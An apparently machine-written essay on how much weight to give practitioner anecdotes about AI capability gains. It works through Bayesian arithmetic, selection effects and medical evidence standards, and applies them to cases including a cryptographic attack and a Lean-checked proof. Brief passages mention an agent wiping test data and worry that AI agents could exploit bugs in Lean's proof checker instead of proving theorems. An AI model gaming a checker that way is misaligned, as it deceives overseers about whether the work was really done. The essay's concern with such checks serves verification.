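# How Much Weight to Give Practitioner Anecdotes About AI Capability Gains

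## Practitioner reports and the four claims drawn from them

People who use AI systems at work often publicly describe what the systems did. A programmer posts that a coding agent (a program in which an AI model writes code, runs it and fixes its own mistakes) finished a month of work overnight. A security researcher writes up a flaw that a model found in widely used software, or a mathematician credits a model with the decisive step of a proof. Managers, forecasters and officials read these accounts and disagree widely on how much weight to give them.

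A practitioner anecdote is a report by someone who used AI in their own work, made outside any study designed in advance. It may be true, precise and written by the best person in the field, but its author did not decide beforehand what would count as a success or promise to publish the result either way. Reports of failure also count, such as an engineer's account of an agent wiping her test data.

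Medicine has the same problem with patients' stories. *The weakness of one* (Irwig et al., 2008), a chapter of a guide to health advice, contrasts anecdotal evidence, which comes from individual experience, with probabilistic evidence, which estimates from large numbers of people how likely an outcome is. It quotes the physician David Eddy, who wrote in 1992 that an anecdote "is useful for documenting that the outcome can occur" but gives no information about how often it occurs or whether an intervention changes that frequency. Eddy was writing about treatments, but his division works for AI with one addition. AI models, unlike drugs, change from year to year, so people also use anecdotes to argue about how fast the models are changing.

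That makes four claims:

- an existence claim, that an AI system has done a certain thing at least once;
- a frequency claim, that a system succeeds at a kind of task in a certain share of attempts;
- an uplift claim, that people achieve more with AI than the same people would have achieved without it;
- a trend claim, that AI capability is rising, and at what rate.

### One report, four readings

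In an invented example, the head of engineering at a mid-sized company writes, "An agent rebuilt our billing system in an afternoon." She is honest, and nobody paid her to write it.

Her sentence is decent evidence for an existence claim, but it is unclear which one. "Rebuilt" could mean anything from a system that has charged real customers for a month without an error to one that has the same screens and menus but isn't yet connected to a bank. "An agent" could mean an agent that an engineer corrected forty times. If the company publishes the code, or lets an outsider compare the old invoices with the new ones, readers have something to check and her honesty matters much less.

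She has told them almost nothing about frequency, because they do not know the denominator, the total number of attempts including failures. The company may have tried only once. Or eleven teams may each have tried to rebuild a system that spring, with only billing succeeding, and she could have written exactly the same sentence about a success rate of 1 in 11. Eddy's "no information" is slightly too strong, since one real success rules out a rate of zero, but it rules out little else.

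An uplift claim needs a comparison, and she made none. If the original system took her team eight months, dividing that by the afternoon the rebuild took would overstate the gain, because the team also had to find out what the system should do, such as which tax rules apply and what happens when a customer cancels halfway through a month. The agent had a finished system to copy. The fair comparison is with the same engineers rebuilding the same system today without AI, and nobody timed that. Readers also don't know whether the rebuild was worth having. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an example of a large speed gain with a small value gain in a May 2026 report on its survey of 349 technical workers. A researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken her much longer by hand, but the dashboard matters little to the project.

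A claim about a trend needs evidence from at least two dates, and the billing story covers only one. It would help if she added that last year's model had failed at the same job with the same instructions and the same amount of human help. Without a comparison like that, a reader who notices more of these posts every month cannot tell whether the models improved or more people started trying them. If a model succeeds at one job in twenty and twice as many people try it, the number of success stories roughly doubles even though the model hasn't changed.

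In January 2026, a real report went through much of this examination in public within about a day. Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, wrote on X that her colleagues had been trying since the previous year to build distributed agent orchestrators, systems that coordinate several AI agents. She had described the problem to Claude Code, a coding agent from Google's competitor Anthropic, and "it generated what we built last year in an hour", as quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. The post drew 5.4 million views within hours, according to PPC Land's *Google engineer's Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams*.

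Dogan then gave more background, according to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team ...* (2026). Google had built several versions over the year, with no clear winner. Hers was a toy version, not fit for production, and agents could produce one in about an hour when prompted with the best ideas that had survived. These details narrow the existence claim, but it still holds, because an agent had turned a three-paragraph description into a useful starting point whose quality surprised an expert. They weaken the uplift claim much more, because the year and the hour didn't cover the same work. Google's engineers had spent part of that year finding out which ideas would survive.

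Dogan also made a trend claim, and she supported it better than most people do by comparing AI's progress with her own past expectations. She recalled that AI tools could complete single lines of code in 2022 and could create and restructure entire codebases by 2025, a level that in 2023 she had thought was five years away. This comparison still relies on one person's memory of what she expected. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, a conference talk on large language models, Willison (2026) placed an "inflection point" in November 2025, when the title of best model changed hands five times. He added that the title depended "mostly on vibes", meaning users' general impressions.

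### What other kinds of evidence add

Researchers have ways to estimate the missing denominator and the missing comparison, but each has drawbacks. METR's survey report compares benchmarks, surveys, observational data and randomised trials. The table adds anecdotes to that comparison.

| Kind of evidence | What it does well | What it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring | Anyone with access can rerun it on a new model and compare the scores. | It often covers only tasks that are cheap to grade, and scores may overstate performance in real work. |
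| Survey | It reaches many people cheaply, including staff inside AI companies. | Respondents struggle to estimate what they would have achieved without AI. |
| Observational data: records of ordinary use | It covers a huge number and range of real tasks. | People choose when to use AI, so the tasks done with it differ from the rest to begin with. |
| Randomised controlled trial | It isolates the difference that AI made. | It is very expensive, and the result can be hard to carry over to other work. |
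| Practitioner anecdote | It can appear within hours, from work that no study covers. | It usually lacks both the failed attempts and a comparison. |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem with benchmarks the "evaluation gap". They write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific synthesis that began with a 2023 summit of governments, that models often do better on tests before release than in practical use, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

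The randomised trial is the method that most directly supplies the comparison missing from the billing story. Researchers choose at random which people work with AI, or which tasks are done with it. If the numbers are large enough, the groups with and without AI will be about equal in skill, motivation and task difficulty, and in differences that nobody thought to record, so a clear gap between their results most likely comes from the AI.

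A medical example from Irwig and colleagues shows why the second group matters. A review covered six trials that randomly assigned 401 children with persistent runny noses to antibiotics or placebo pills. By the end of the course, 60 in 100 of the children on antibiotics had recovered, and any of their parents might have sincerely said the drug worked. But 44 in 100 of the children on placebo had recovered too. The antibiotics accounted for about 16 recoveries in 100, and no parent could know whether their own child was among the 16.

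In practice, assessors combine the methods. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team reviewed internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. What an engineer tells an interviewer is similar to what she might post online, but an interviewer can ask about the failures.

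### Deciding before the studies arrive

Anecdotes would matter much less if everyone could wait for trials, but the models change while the trials run. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report from November, that the capabilities that bear on AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. By the time a year-long trial is published, its readers may well be using newer models than its participants did. When METR reviewed the evidence on productivity in May 2026, it found that the most relevant experiments, apart from its own, mostly dated from 2024 or earlier.

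People make decisions without waiting for this. The documents Anthropic published with its models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 included productivity surveys with fewer than 20 respondents. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The expected number of research articles cited in a typical business comment was 83% lower than the number of websites, a category that includes news stories and social media posts. Across all commenters, 41.9% of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review. Regulators therefore receive plenty of informal material, but the anecdotal share of what they read is unknown because Tran and colleagues did not count practitioner reports separately.

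Sometimes better evidence exists but outsiders cannot see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions leave the public with less evidence than the assessors saw.

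Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. People who rely on practitioner reports in the meantime can believe too much because of a vivid success, or dismiss a true report because it is not a study.

In *We need more science in the judgment of AI*, Lampa (2026) worries about people who believe in AI's capability gains. He argues that observers who set no criteria before a test adjust their expectations to fit the result. His example is the small computer game that a model writes in one go, which impresses people even though the training data is full of similar games. His point about criteria is good, but his own counterexample is also an anecdote. A group stopped using models to translate biology software directly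 into another programming language because the models mishandled too many unusual cases, which shows only that the approach fell short there.

A vivid failure can mislead as badly as a vivid success. Irwig and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a drug to prevent blood clots, and the patient has a brain bleed. The doctor is shaken and withholds the drug from the next patient, who has a stroke. She could have learned from trials that, among 1,000 people like the first patient, a year of treatment prevents about 120 strokes and causes about 5 brain bleeds.

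Yet the same authors, who are critical of reasoning from anecdotes, point out that doctors adopted penicillin without long-term trials because its effects were so striking. Greenberg and M. (2025) argue in *When Anecdotes Provide Strong Evidence* that a single case can justify a large change of belief if the improvement would have been very unlikely without the treatment. They add that such a case shows only that the treatment worked for one person, and that it may not work for most.

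That restriction often matters less for AI than for medicine. A patient needs to know how frequently a drug works to judge whether it is likely to work for her. A government worried that some model can break into a power company's network has a problem as soon as the existence claim is true, so it would make little sense to ask for a randomised trial first. But a firm that wants to halve its engineering staff because of the billing story needs to know about frequency and uplift, which requires information about the attempts that failed and what its engineers would have managed without the agent.

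## How far one report should change a belief

The firm that wants to halve its engineering staff has only the billing post to go on. Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*, a likelihood expresses how well a hypothesis predicts the data. If two hypotheses predict a post equally well, the ratio is 1, and reading the post should not change the odds between them, however impressive the post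 is.

Suppose the managers think the agent succeeds at either 1 in 10 jobs of this kind or 1 in 1,000, and they give the higher rate a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4. They pick one system, announce that the agent will try to rebuild it on Monday, and the rebuild works. That result was 100 times more probable at a success rate of 10% than at 0.1%, so the likelihood ratio is 100. Multiplying the original odds by 100 gives 100 to 4, so the managers should now be about 96% confident in the higher rate. A failure would only have lowered their confidence to about 18%, because failure was likely at either rate.

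The post is different evidence because the managers know only that they heard of a success, and a success is much more likely to happen somewhere than in a trial they chose beforehand.

### Ten thousand attempts

Suppose N companies try the job, each succeeds with probability p, and every company that succeeds posts about it. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The managers therefore hear of at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table compares this probability for the two guesses.

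| Companies that try | Chance of a post if p is 0.1% | Chance of a post if p is 10% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 65.1% | 65 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.997% | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | practically 100% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | practically 100% | 1.00005 |

With 10,000 attempts, the managers were going to read a success story whichever guess was right, so they should stay at their initial 20%. The post loses most of its value as evidence at around 1,000 attempts, because by then even an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will probably have succeeded at least once.

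The results of different attempts are correlated. If the agent fails on one company's old invoicing code, it will probably fail on similar code elsewhere, so 10,000 attempts may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones. The post is therefore stronger evidence than the bottom row of the table implies, though how much stronger is hard for an outsider to estimate.

This arithmetic explains one honest disagreement between people who use AI and people who read about it. The head of engineering who wrote the post chose her billing system before she knew how the rebuild would go. If it was her only attempt, her own likelihood ratio is 100, and she is right to change her mind a great deal. Her readers have less reason to change theirs, because if her attempt had failed, they would have read somebody else's success story. A success reported by a colleague at the next desk falls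 between these two cases. If the colleague would have complained at lunch about a failure, her success is nearly as strong evidence as the Monday trial.

Stories of failure work the same way. If 10,000 people each give one job to an agent that makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 jobs, about ten of them will have a disaster to post about. Someone who reads one of those posts learns very little about how reliable the agent is.

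Counting the posts would help, since 10,000 attempts should produce about 1,000 successes at the higher rate and about 10 at the lower. But the count depends just as much on the share of successful companies that post. If only 1 in 100 does, the higher rate also leads to about 10 posts, as many as the lower rate would if every successful company posted.

### What the speaker would have said otherwise

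An obvious objection is that the billing rebuild did succeed, and success at that particular company is 100 times more likely if the agent is good. It seems odd that this evidence should stop counting because other companies were trying too.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, show that being told a fact can be treated as learning that it is true only if the chance of being told is the same in every situation where the fact is true. Suppose the managers see just one success post, picked at random from all those written. At the higher rate there are about 1,000 posts, so a successful billing team has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one they read about. At the lower rate there are about 10 posts, so its chance is about 1 in 10. The team's success favours the better agent by 100 to 1, but given that success, the managers' reading about this team favours the worse agent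 by 100 to 1, so the two cancel.

Grünwald and Halpern find that their condition holds rather rarely. They also point out that a person needs a list of everything she might have heard, and the chance of hearing each item, to do the calculation properly. Nobody has such a list for social media, and people often see what belonged on it only after the message arrives.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, makes the same point with a coin that is biased two to one, either towards heads or towards tails, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, he writes, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. It is easy to put numbers on this:

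- If the speaker had decided in advance to report flips 4, 6 and 9, the three heads give a likelihood ratio of 8, and the chance that the coin favours heads is 89%.
- If he always names three heads when there are at least three, and says nothing otherwise, the chance is about 59%.
- If he names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is about 6%.

People who discuss these problems call such reports filtered evidence, which LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines as evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. This selection can happen without anyone intending it. In the example of the 10,000 companies, each company that succeeded told the truth about its only attempt, and the selection occurred because the rest had nothing they wanted to post.

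Filtered evidence still deserves some weight. Yudkowsky warns against using the idea of filtering to dismiss whatever evidence one dislikes, and a fact remains true after someone has selected it. In the comments under the original essay, he describes a salesman who says only true things in favour of his product. The listener's confidence should rise with each good point and then drop sharply when the salesman stops, because she has just learned that he has no more. Similarly, each item on a list of the best things people have done with a new model is a reason to think better of the model. If the list ends after six items, that is a reason to think a little worse of the model, at least if the author was looking hard for more.

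### Mistaken reports and retellings

So far we have assumed that every report is true. But people misread test results, overlook the help they gave, or call a system rebuilt when half of it is missing. Even a small rate of such mistakes can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose the managers in the Monday trial have a 1% chance of wrongly announcing success after a failure. The likelihood ratio then falls from 100 to just under 10. If the agent succeeds only once in 1,000 tries, 1,000 such trials would produce about 1 true announcement of success and 10 false ones.

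In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that the event had happened or that the speaker should "either deceive or be deceived". Hume described this weighing as subtracting the weaker evidence from the stronger, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, calls both the interpretation and the assessment of Hume's argument about miracles highly controversial. For ordinary claims, though, the comparison is sound, and a report is good evidence when a true report is much more probable than a false one.

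Readers can easily overrate a careful engineer's report when they are hearing from her only because she reported a success. She may be mistaken about a success only once in 10,000 attempts, but if 10,000 equally careful engineers attempt a job that the agent cannot do at all, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will report a success. If the agent instead succeeds once in 1,000 tries, at least one such report is almost certain. The likelihood ratio between these two cases is only about 1.6, so the report is weak evidence even that the agent can do the job at all. An output that others can test for themselves removes much of this problem.

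Hume also discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", because he had never seen anything like water turning solid and should have needed very strong testimony to believe it, even though he turned out to be wrong. In a footnote, Hume explains that the prince had no experience of cold climates, and that water doesn't freeze gradually, so watching it cool in a warm country gives no hint that it can freeze. Similarly, an engineer who has watched agents fail at a job for two years has good reason to want strong evidence that a new one can do it. But her experience is of older agents, so it should not count as proof against the new one.

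Hume lists several reasons to suspect testimony, including that the witnesses contradict each other, are few, or have an interest in what they affirm. In the second part of the essay, he complains that no miracle in history has had enough witnesses of good sense, education and integrity. More witnesses help only if each one saw something separately. Suppose a report of a success has a likelihood ratio of 3 for some claim. Five reports from people who each ran their own test have a combined ratio of 3⁵, or 243, while five posts about the same test still have a ratio of 3.

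Online, it is easy to mistake retellings of one event for separate reports. Someone who read ten commentaries on Jaana Dogan's post about Claude Code had still learned of only one event. A retelling adds evidence about the agent only if the person retelling it did something new, such as giving the same agent the same description and checking the result. Ten people who copy a prompt that has already worked are running ten tests of that prompt, but they learn less about how the agent handles other instructions.

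### Silence and the number of users

When a success story was almost certain to appear, seeing it provides almost no evidence, but not seeing it would be strong evidence that the agent can't do the job. Suppose again that 10,000 people try a job and everyone who succeeds says so. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 tries, the chance of hearing nothing is about 0.005%. If it can never do the job, the chance is 100%, leaving aside mistaken reports. Hearing no success stories therefore favors the second possibility over the first by a likelihood ratio of about 22,000.

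This depends heavily on people reporting their successes. If 1 success in 10 becomes public, the ratio falls from 22,000 to about 2.7. If 1 in 100 does, the ratio is about 1.1, and silence is practically no evidence to outsiders. So silence is strong evidence when many people are trying a task and success would make them famous, such as solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. It is weak evidence about break-ins to company networks, because a criminal who succeeds with an AI system has every reason to keep quiet, and the victim may too. It is also weak in the first days after a release, when few people have tried anything difficult.

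A first report of success after a period of silence can be good evidence for a trend claim. Suppose 10,000 people tried a job with last year's model and nobody reported a success, then another 10,000 try it with this year's model and somebody does. If the success rate had stayed the same, the chance of this sequence would be at most 25%, whatever the rate, because a rate high enough to make this year's report likely would also have made last year's silence unlikely. If the model went from never succeeding to succeeding 1 time in 10, the sequence was practically certain. The likelihood ratio therefore favours that improvement over no change by at least 4 to 1.

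That calculation assumes that equally many people tried in both years. If ten times as many tried this year, an unchanged success rate could produce no report last year and a report this year with a probability of up to about 72%, and the minimum ratio falls from 4 to about 1.4. User growth alone can therefore make a capability look new. A model that succeeds at a task once in a million attempts has about a 1% chance of having done it after 10,000 attempts, a 63% chance after a million, and near certainty after ten million. Readers would see no successes for a long time, then a first one followed by several more, even though the model had not changed.

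The most impressive report also gets more impressive as more people try. If scores on a task follow a bell curve around the model's average, the best of 1,000 results will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the model's average, and the best of 100,000 will be about 4.4 above it. Someone who follows only the best result would see an improvement of more than one standard deviation that came entirely from the extra attempts.

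A reader who knew the number of attempts could correct for the inflation in a best result, and might then learn more from it than from a typical one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the best of several results with a single random one. When the results follow a bell curve, the best result is more informative, increasingly so as the number of attempts grows. The top scores bunch closely together, so subtracting the expected inflation leaves a precise estimate. With exponential noise, where freak high scores are more common, the best result is less informative than a random one. Readers of AI anecdotes can't make this correction because they know neither the number of attempts nor the shape of the distribution.

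People often start using a model because it has become good enough to be worth the trouble, so a jump in the number of users is some evidence of improvement.

### Reading bad news into silence

Economists have studied what happens when one side of a sale knows the facts and chooses which to disclose. Their best-known result, surprisingly, is that the seller tells the whole truth. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. He may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes by the same reasoning that there are exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being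 vague.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman holds back is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". In a variant closer to a social media post, the buyer has time for only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported.

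These models do not justify treating a missing success rate in an AI anecdote as a sign that the rate was low, because they assume the audience knows whether the reporter has the missing information. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom notes that the amount of data could instead be unknown and impossible to verify, but does not explore that case. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) credits later work, including Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), with showing that full disclosure breaks down when the audience is unsure whether the other side has any information.

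Suppose 50 of 100 firms have tested an agent. It worked at 25 of them, and those 25 announced it. The other 75 firms are silent, but only 25 of them had a failure, so a sceptic who assumes that a silent firm's test went badly is wrong two times out of three. Outsiders can't tell a firm whose test failed from the 50 that never ran one, so it has no reason to speak up.

The models also rely on one person having all the bad news. Grossman's seller loses money if buyers distrust him, so their distrust leads him to disclose it. With practitioner anecdotes, the failures are spread among thousands of people who have nothing to sell. Suspicion of the head of engineering, who may already have told readers everything she knows, will not make ten strangers at other companies write up their failed attempts. Grossman also assumes that disclosure is no burden, but writing up a failure properly can take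 an evening and may embarrass the writer.

Even when the assumptions hold, people are often not sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran laboratory sessions with 324 participants. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more when the guess was accurate, and the first player earned more when it was high. In theory, everyone with a 2 or more should reveal it. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 did so, but most players with a 2 stayed silent and earned more as a result, because the guessers tended to guess too high. Play reached the theoretical result only when participants switched roles and learned the true number after each of the 45 rounds. People who read about AI online almost never get such feedback.

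A person with many true stories can mislead by choosing which one to tell. Haghtalab and colleagues study a sender who can pass on only one of her many true anecdotes and wants the audience to lean further in some direction than it would choose to. She probably has an anecdote that is almost exactly representative, but she sends one near the extreme. An audience that knows how many anecdotes she has can correct for the slant, but its estimate is still less precise because extreme cases are a noisy guide to the truth. If freak results are common enough, the audience may learn more from someone who shares its aims and has a single story than from an expert with a great many. When the sender can commit in advance to a rule for choosing, she generally picks the most representative anecdote. A programmer could do something similar by promising to post the result of whatever job she gives the agent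 each Friday.

Disclosure theory applies best to companies that sell AI. A developer that publishes one spectacular demonstration has probably run the same task many times, and its customers know that it could report how often the model succeeded. If it doesn't report a success rate, they have some reason to suspect that the rate is low. Their suspicion should be weaker than that of Grossman's apple buyers, because a company may also withhold numbers to keep them from competitors, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions from METR's assessment.

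## When a single report is enough

A missing success rate matters much less when the claim is only that an AI system can do something at all. One real success refutes "AI cannot do this," however many failures came before it, because a system with a true success rate of zero would never succeed. The number of attempts made the billing post weak evidence because the managers were choosing between two success rates that were both above zero.

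The reported success may still be false. When 10,000 careful engineers tried the job, their rare mistakes cut the likelihood ratio to about 1.6. Suppose the engineers are just as careful as before, but an outsider now tests every success they report, using a test that passes one false success in 1,000. The chance that at least one false report passes drops from 63% to about 0.1%, and the ratio rises to about 1,000.

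### Cases that doctors accept without a trial

Medicine worked much of this out while studying side effects. Jeffrey Aronson and Manfred Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, an article in the British Medical Journal, argue that a single case can prove that a drug caused certain kinds of harm. They describe four:

- The drug, or a substance the body makes from it, has built up in the patient, as when a laboratory finds that a kidney stone consists of the drug.
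- The injury has a location or pattern that only the drug explains, such as a burn in the gullet where a tablet lodged.
- A physical or chemical test demonstrates the damage directly.
- The product carried a germ, and the patient caught it.

A patient who never took the drug cannot grow a stone made of it, so the doctor doesn't need a control group. More generally, Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023) argue in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* that a randomised control group adds nothing if the event can happen only with the treatment, or if the outcome without treatment is practically certain, such as death within a short time. Their affiliations include the defibrillator company ZOLL, which would benefit from weaker evidence requirements, but the logic holds regardless. The doctor's reliability also matters less, because a second laboratory can analyse the stone.

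Regulators have long acted on single cases, including many that probably fell short of Aronson and Hauben's standard. According to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, case reports were among the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. That share fell from 85% in the 1950s to 35% after 2000, although the most recent years include few products.

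Benefits are harder to establish than harms of this kind, because many patients get better anyway. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) collected treatments with effects so dramatic that doctors didn't need a trial. They argued that the strength of such evidence depends on the ratio of signal (the effect of the treatment) to noise (what the condition would have done on its own). The evidence is most convincing when the effect is large and appears quickly compared with the normal course of the condition.

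The most extreme example in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* is the "mother's kiss", a way to get a bead out of a child's nostril. A parent presses the other nostril shut and blows into the child's mouth. The paper puts the ratio at around 1,000. A ratio like that could arise, for example, if a bead had been stuck for three hours (10,800 seconds) and came out within ten seconds of the puff. If the bead had been going to fall out at a random moment in that period, the chance of it falling out in those ten seconds would have been about 1 in 1,000.

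The paper's rule of thumb is to accept an effect without a randomised trial if the ratio exceeds 10 and chance alone would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. Laser treatment of port-wine stains, birthmarks that do not fade by themselves, has a ratio of about 80, and an operation for acid reflux has one of about 20. Antibiotics for children's runny noses have a ratio of only about 1.4.

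The examples are all treatments whose effects doctors came to accept, so they cannot show how often a dramatic first impression was wrong. Simulations and empirical work on bias separately support the threshold of 10.

### Applying the criteria to AI

These papers suggest four things to look for in an AI anecdote: a large effect, a stable baseline, a close link in time and no rival explanation. AI reports often easily show a large effect and a close link in time. In the billing story, the ratio of eight months (about 170 working days) to an afternoon (half a day) is about 340. But the baseline is wrong because the agent had a finished system to copy.

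A stable baseline for AI would be a task that capable people had repeatedly failed at with the same information. Long-open mathematical problems come close, and so do security designs that experts have publicly tried to break. If a model is reported to have succeeded at such a task, the main rival explanations are that the result is false, that the answer was in the model's training data, or that a person did the hard part.

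### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message comes from its claimed sender. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for a US government standard. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model working with one researcher, found an attack that halves its effective key size. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

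Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, but they had not settled whether anyone could. Mythos found one, then wrote a program that carried out the attack from start to finish.

Anthropic published demonstration code, so a sceptic with enough computing power can generate a key for the small version, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. She doesn't need to trust Anthropic or understand the mathematics. The attack is still too slow to run against larger keys, and the claim that their effective size has also halved depends on an argument that experts have to read.

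HAWK's designers were well placed to check the attack and had good reason to look for a mistake. Anthropic sent it to them in June and announced it on July 28, so they had at least four weeks to check it. In *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leiden University accepts the finding, even though it helped develop HAWK.

This is a strong case by the medical criteria. Two years of public review is a fair baseline, though outsiders don't know how many hours anyone had spent looking for that symmetry. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and Anthropic describes the human input as mostly project management. Outsiders can confirm the attack by running the code, but they have to take Anthropic's word for who thought of it.

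The same announcement included a second attack, which cost about as much to find and is far harder to check. It targets a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, weakened to 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. In early runs Claude gave up, writing that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. After a few prompts to keep looking for something new, it found a method 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

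The method still requires the attacker to obtain encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it. Mythos found the attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. On the day of the announcement, readers therefore had much better grounds for believing the HAWK result than the AES result, although both came from the same company and model.

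### A proof that a computer can check

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that people claim to have proved it every year and that almost all of them are wrong. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) gives its length as 250,000 pages, which would take a mathematician nearly 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

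Nobody had to do that, because Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

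Checking the proof was fast and cheap. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, contains everything needed to repeat the tests. The quickest test took under four minutes on 64 processor threads and needed about 50 GB of memory. Anyone can rent a machine like that by the hour.

"It compiles in Lean" would not have been enough on its own. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an attempted statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It also discusses 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. In the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, someone who had earlier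 tried to formalise the Riemann hypothesis admitted that he had treated his first version "more like a sketch". He said his new version removed all axioms and placeholders, either of which can let code compile without a real proof.

Xena's post proposes four questions to ask about any such code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used them as criteria. They confirmed that the statement was the right one, the code compiled, it proved exactly that statement, and independent checkers accepted the proof. The post appeared eight days before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could adjust the standard to suit the result.

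A less obvious rival explanation is a flaw in the checker. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has never seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. He responded to the worry with con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

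Lean's official kernel checked the proof behind con-leche, and nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted the Riemann proof. A mistake would therefore have had to get past several different programs, even though the check looks circular because Claude wrote con-leche, under Breitner's supervision, and also helped write the Riemann proof.

The case also avoids much of the selection problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that people could suspect earlier AI results came from famous problems that happened to suit AI, but they had named this problem in advance as a warning sign. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of them rarely update their forecasts, so they probably expected a solution somewhat sooner than that.

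Comparing Claude's work with mathematicians' failed attempts since 1859 exaggerates how much Claude added. Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16. Mathematicians before October did not have that result.

### What a verified success leaves open

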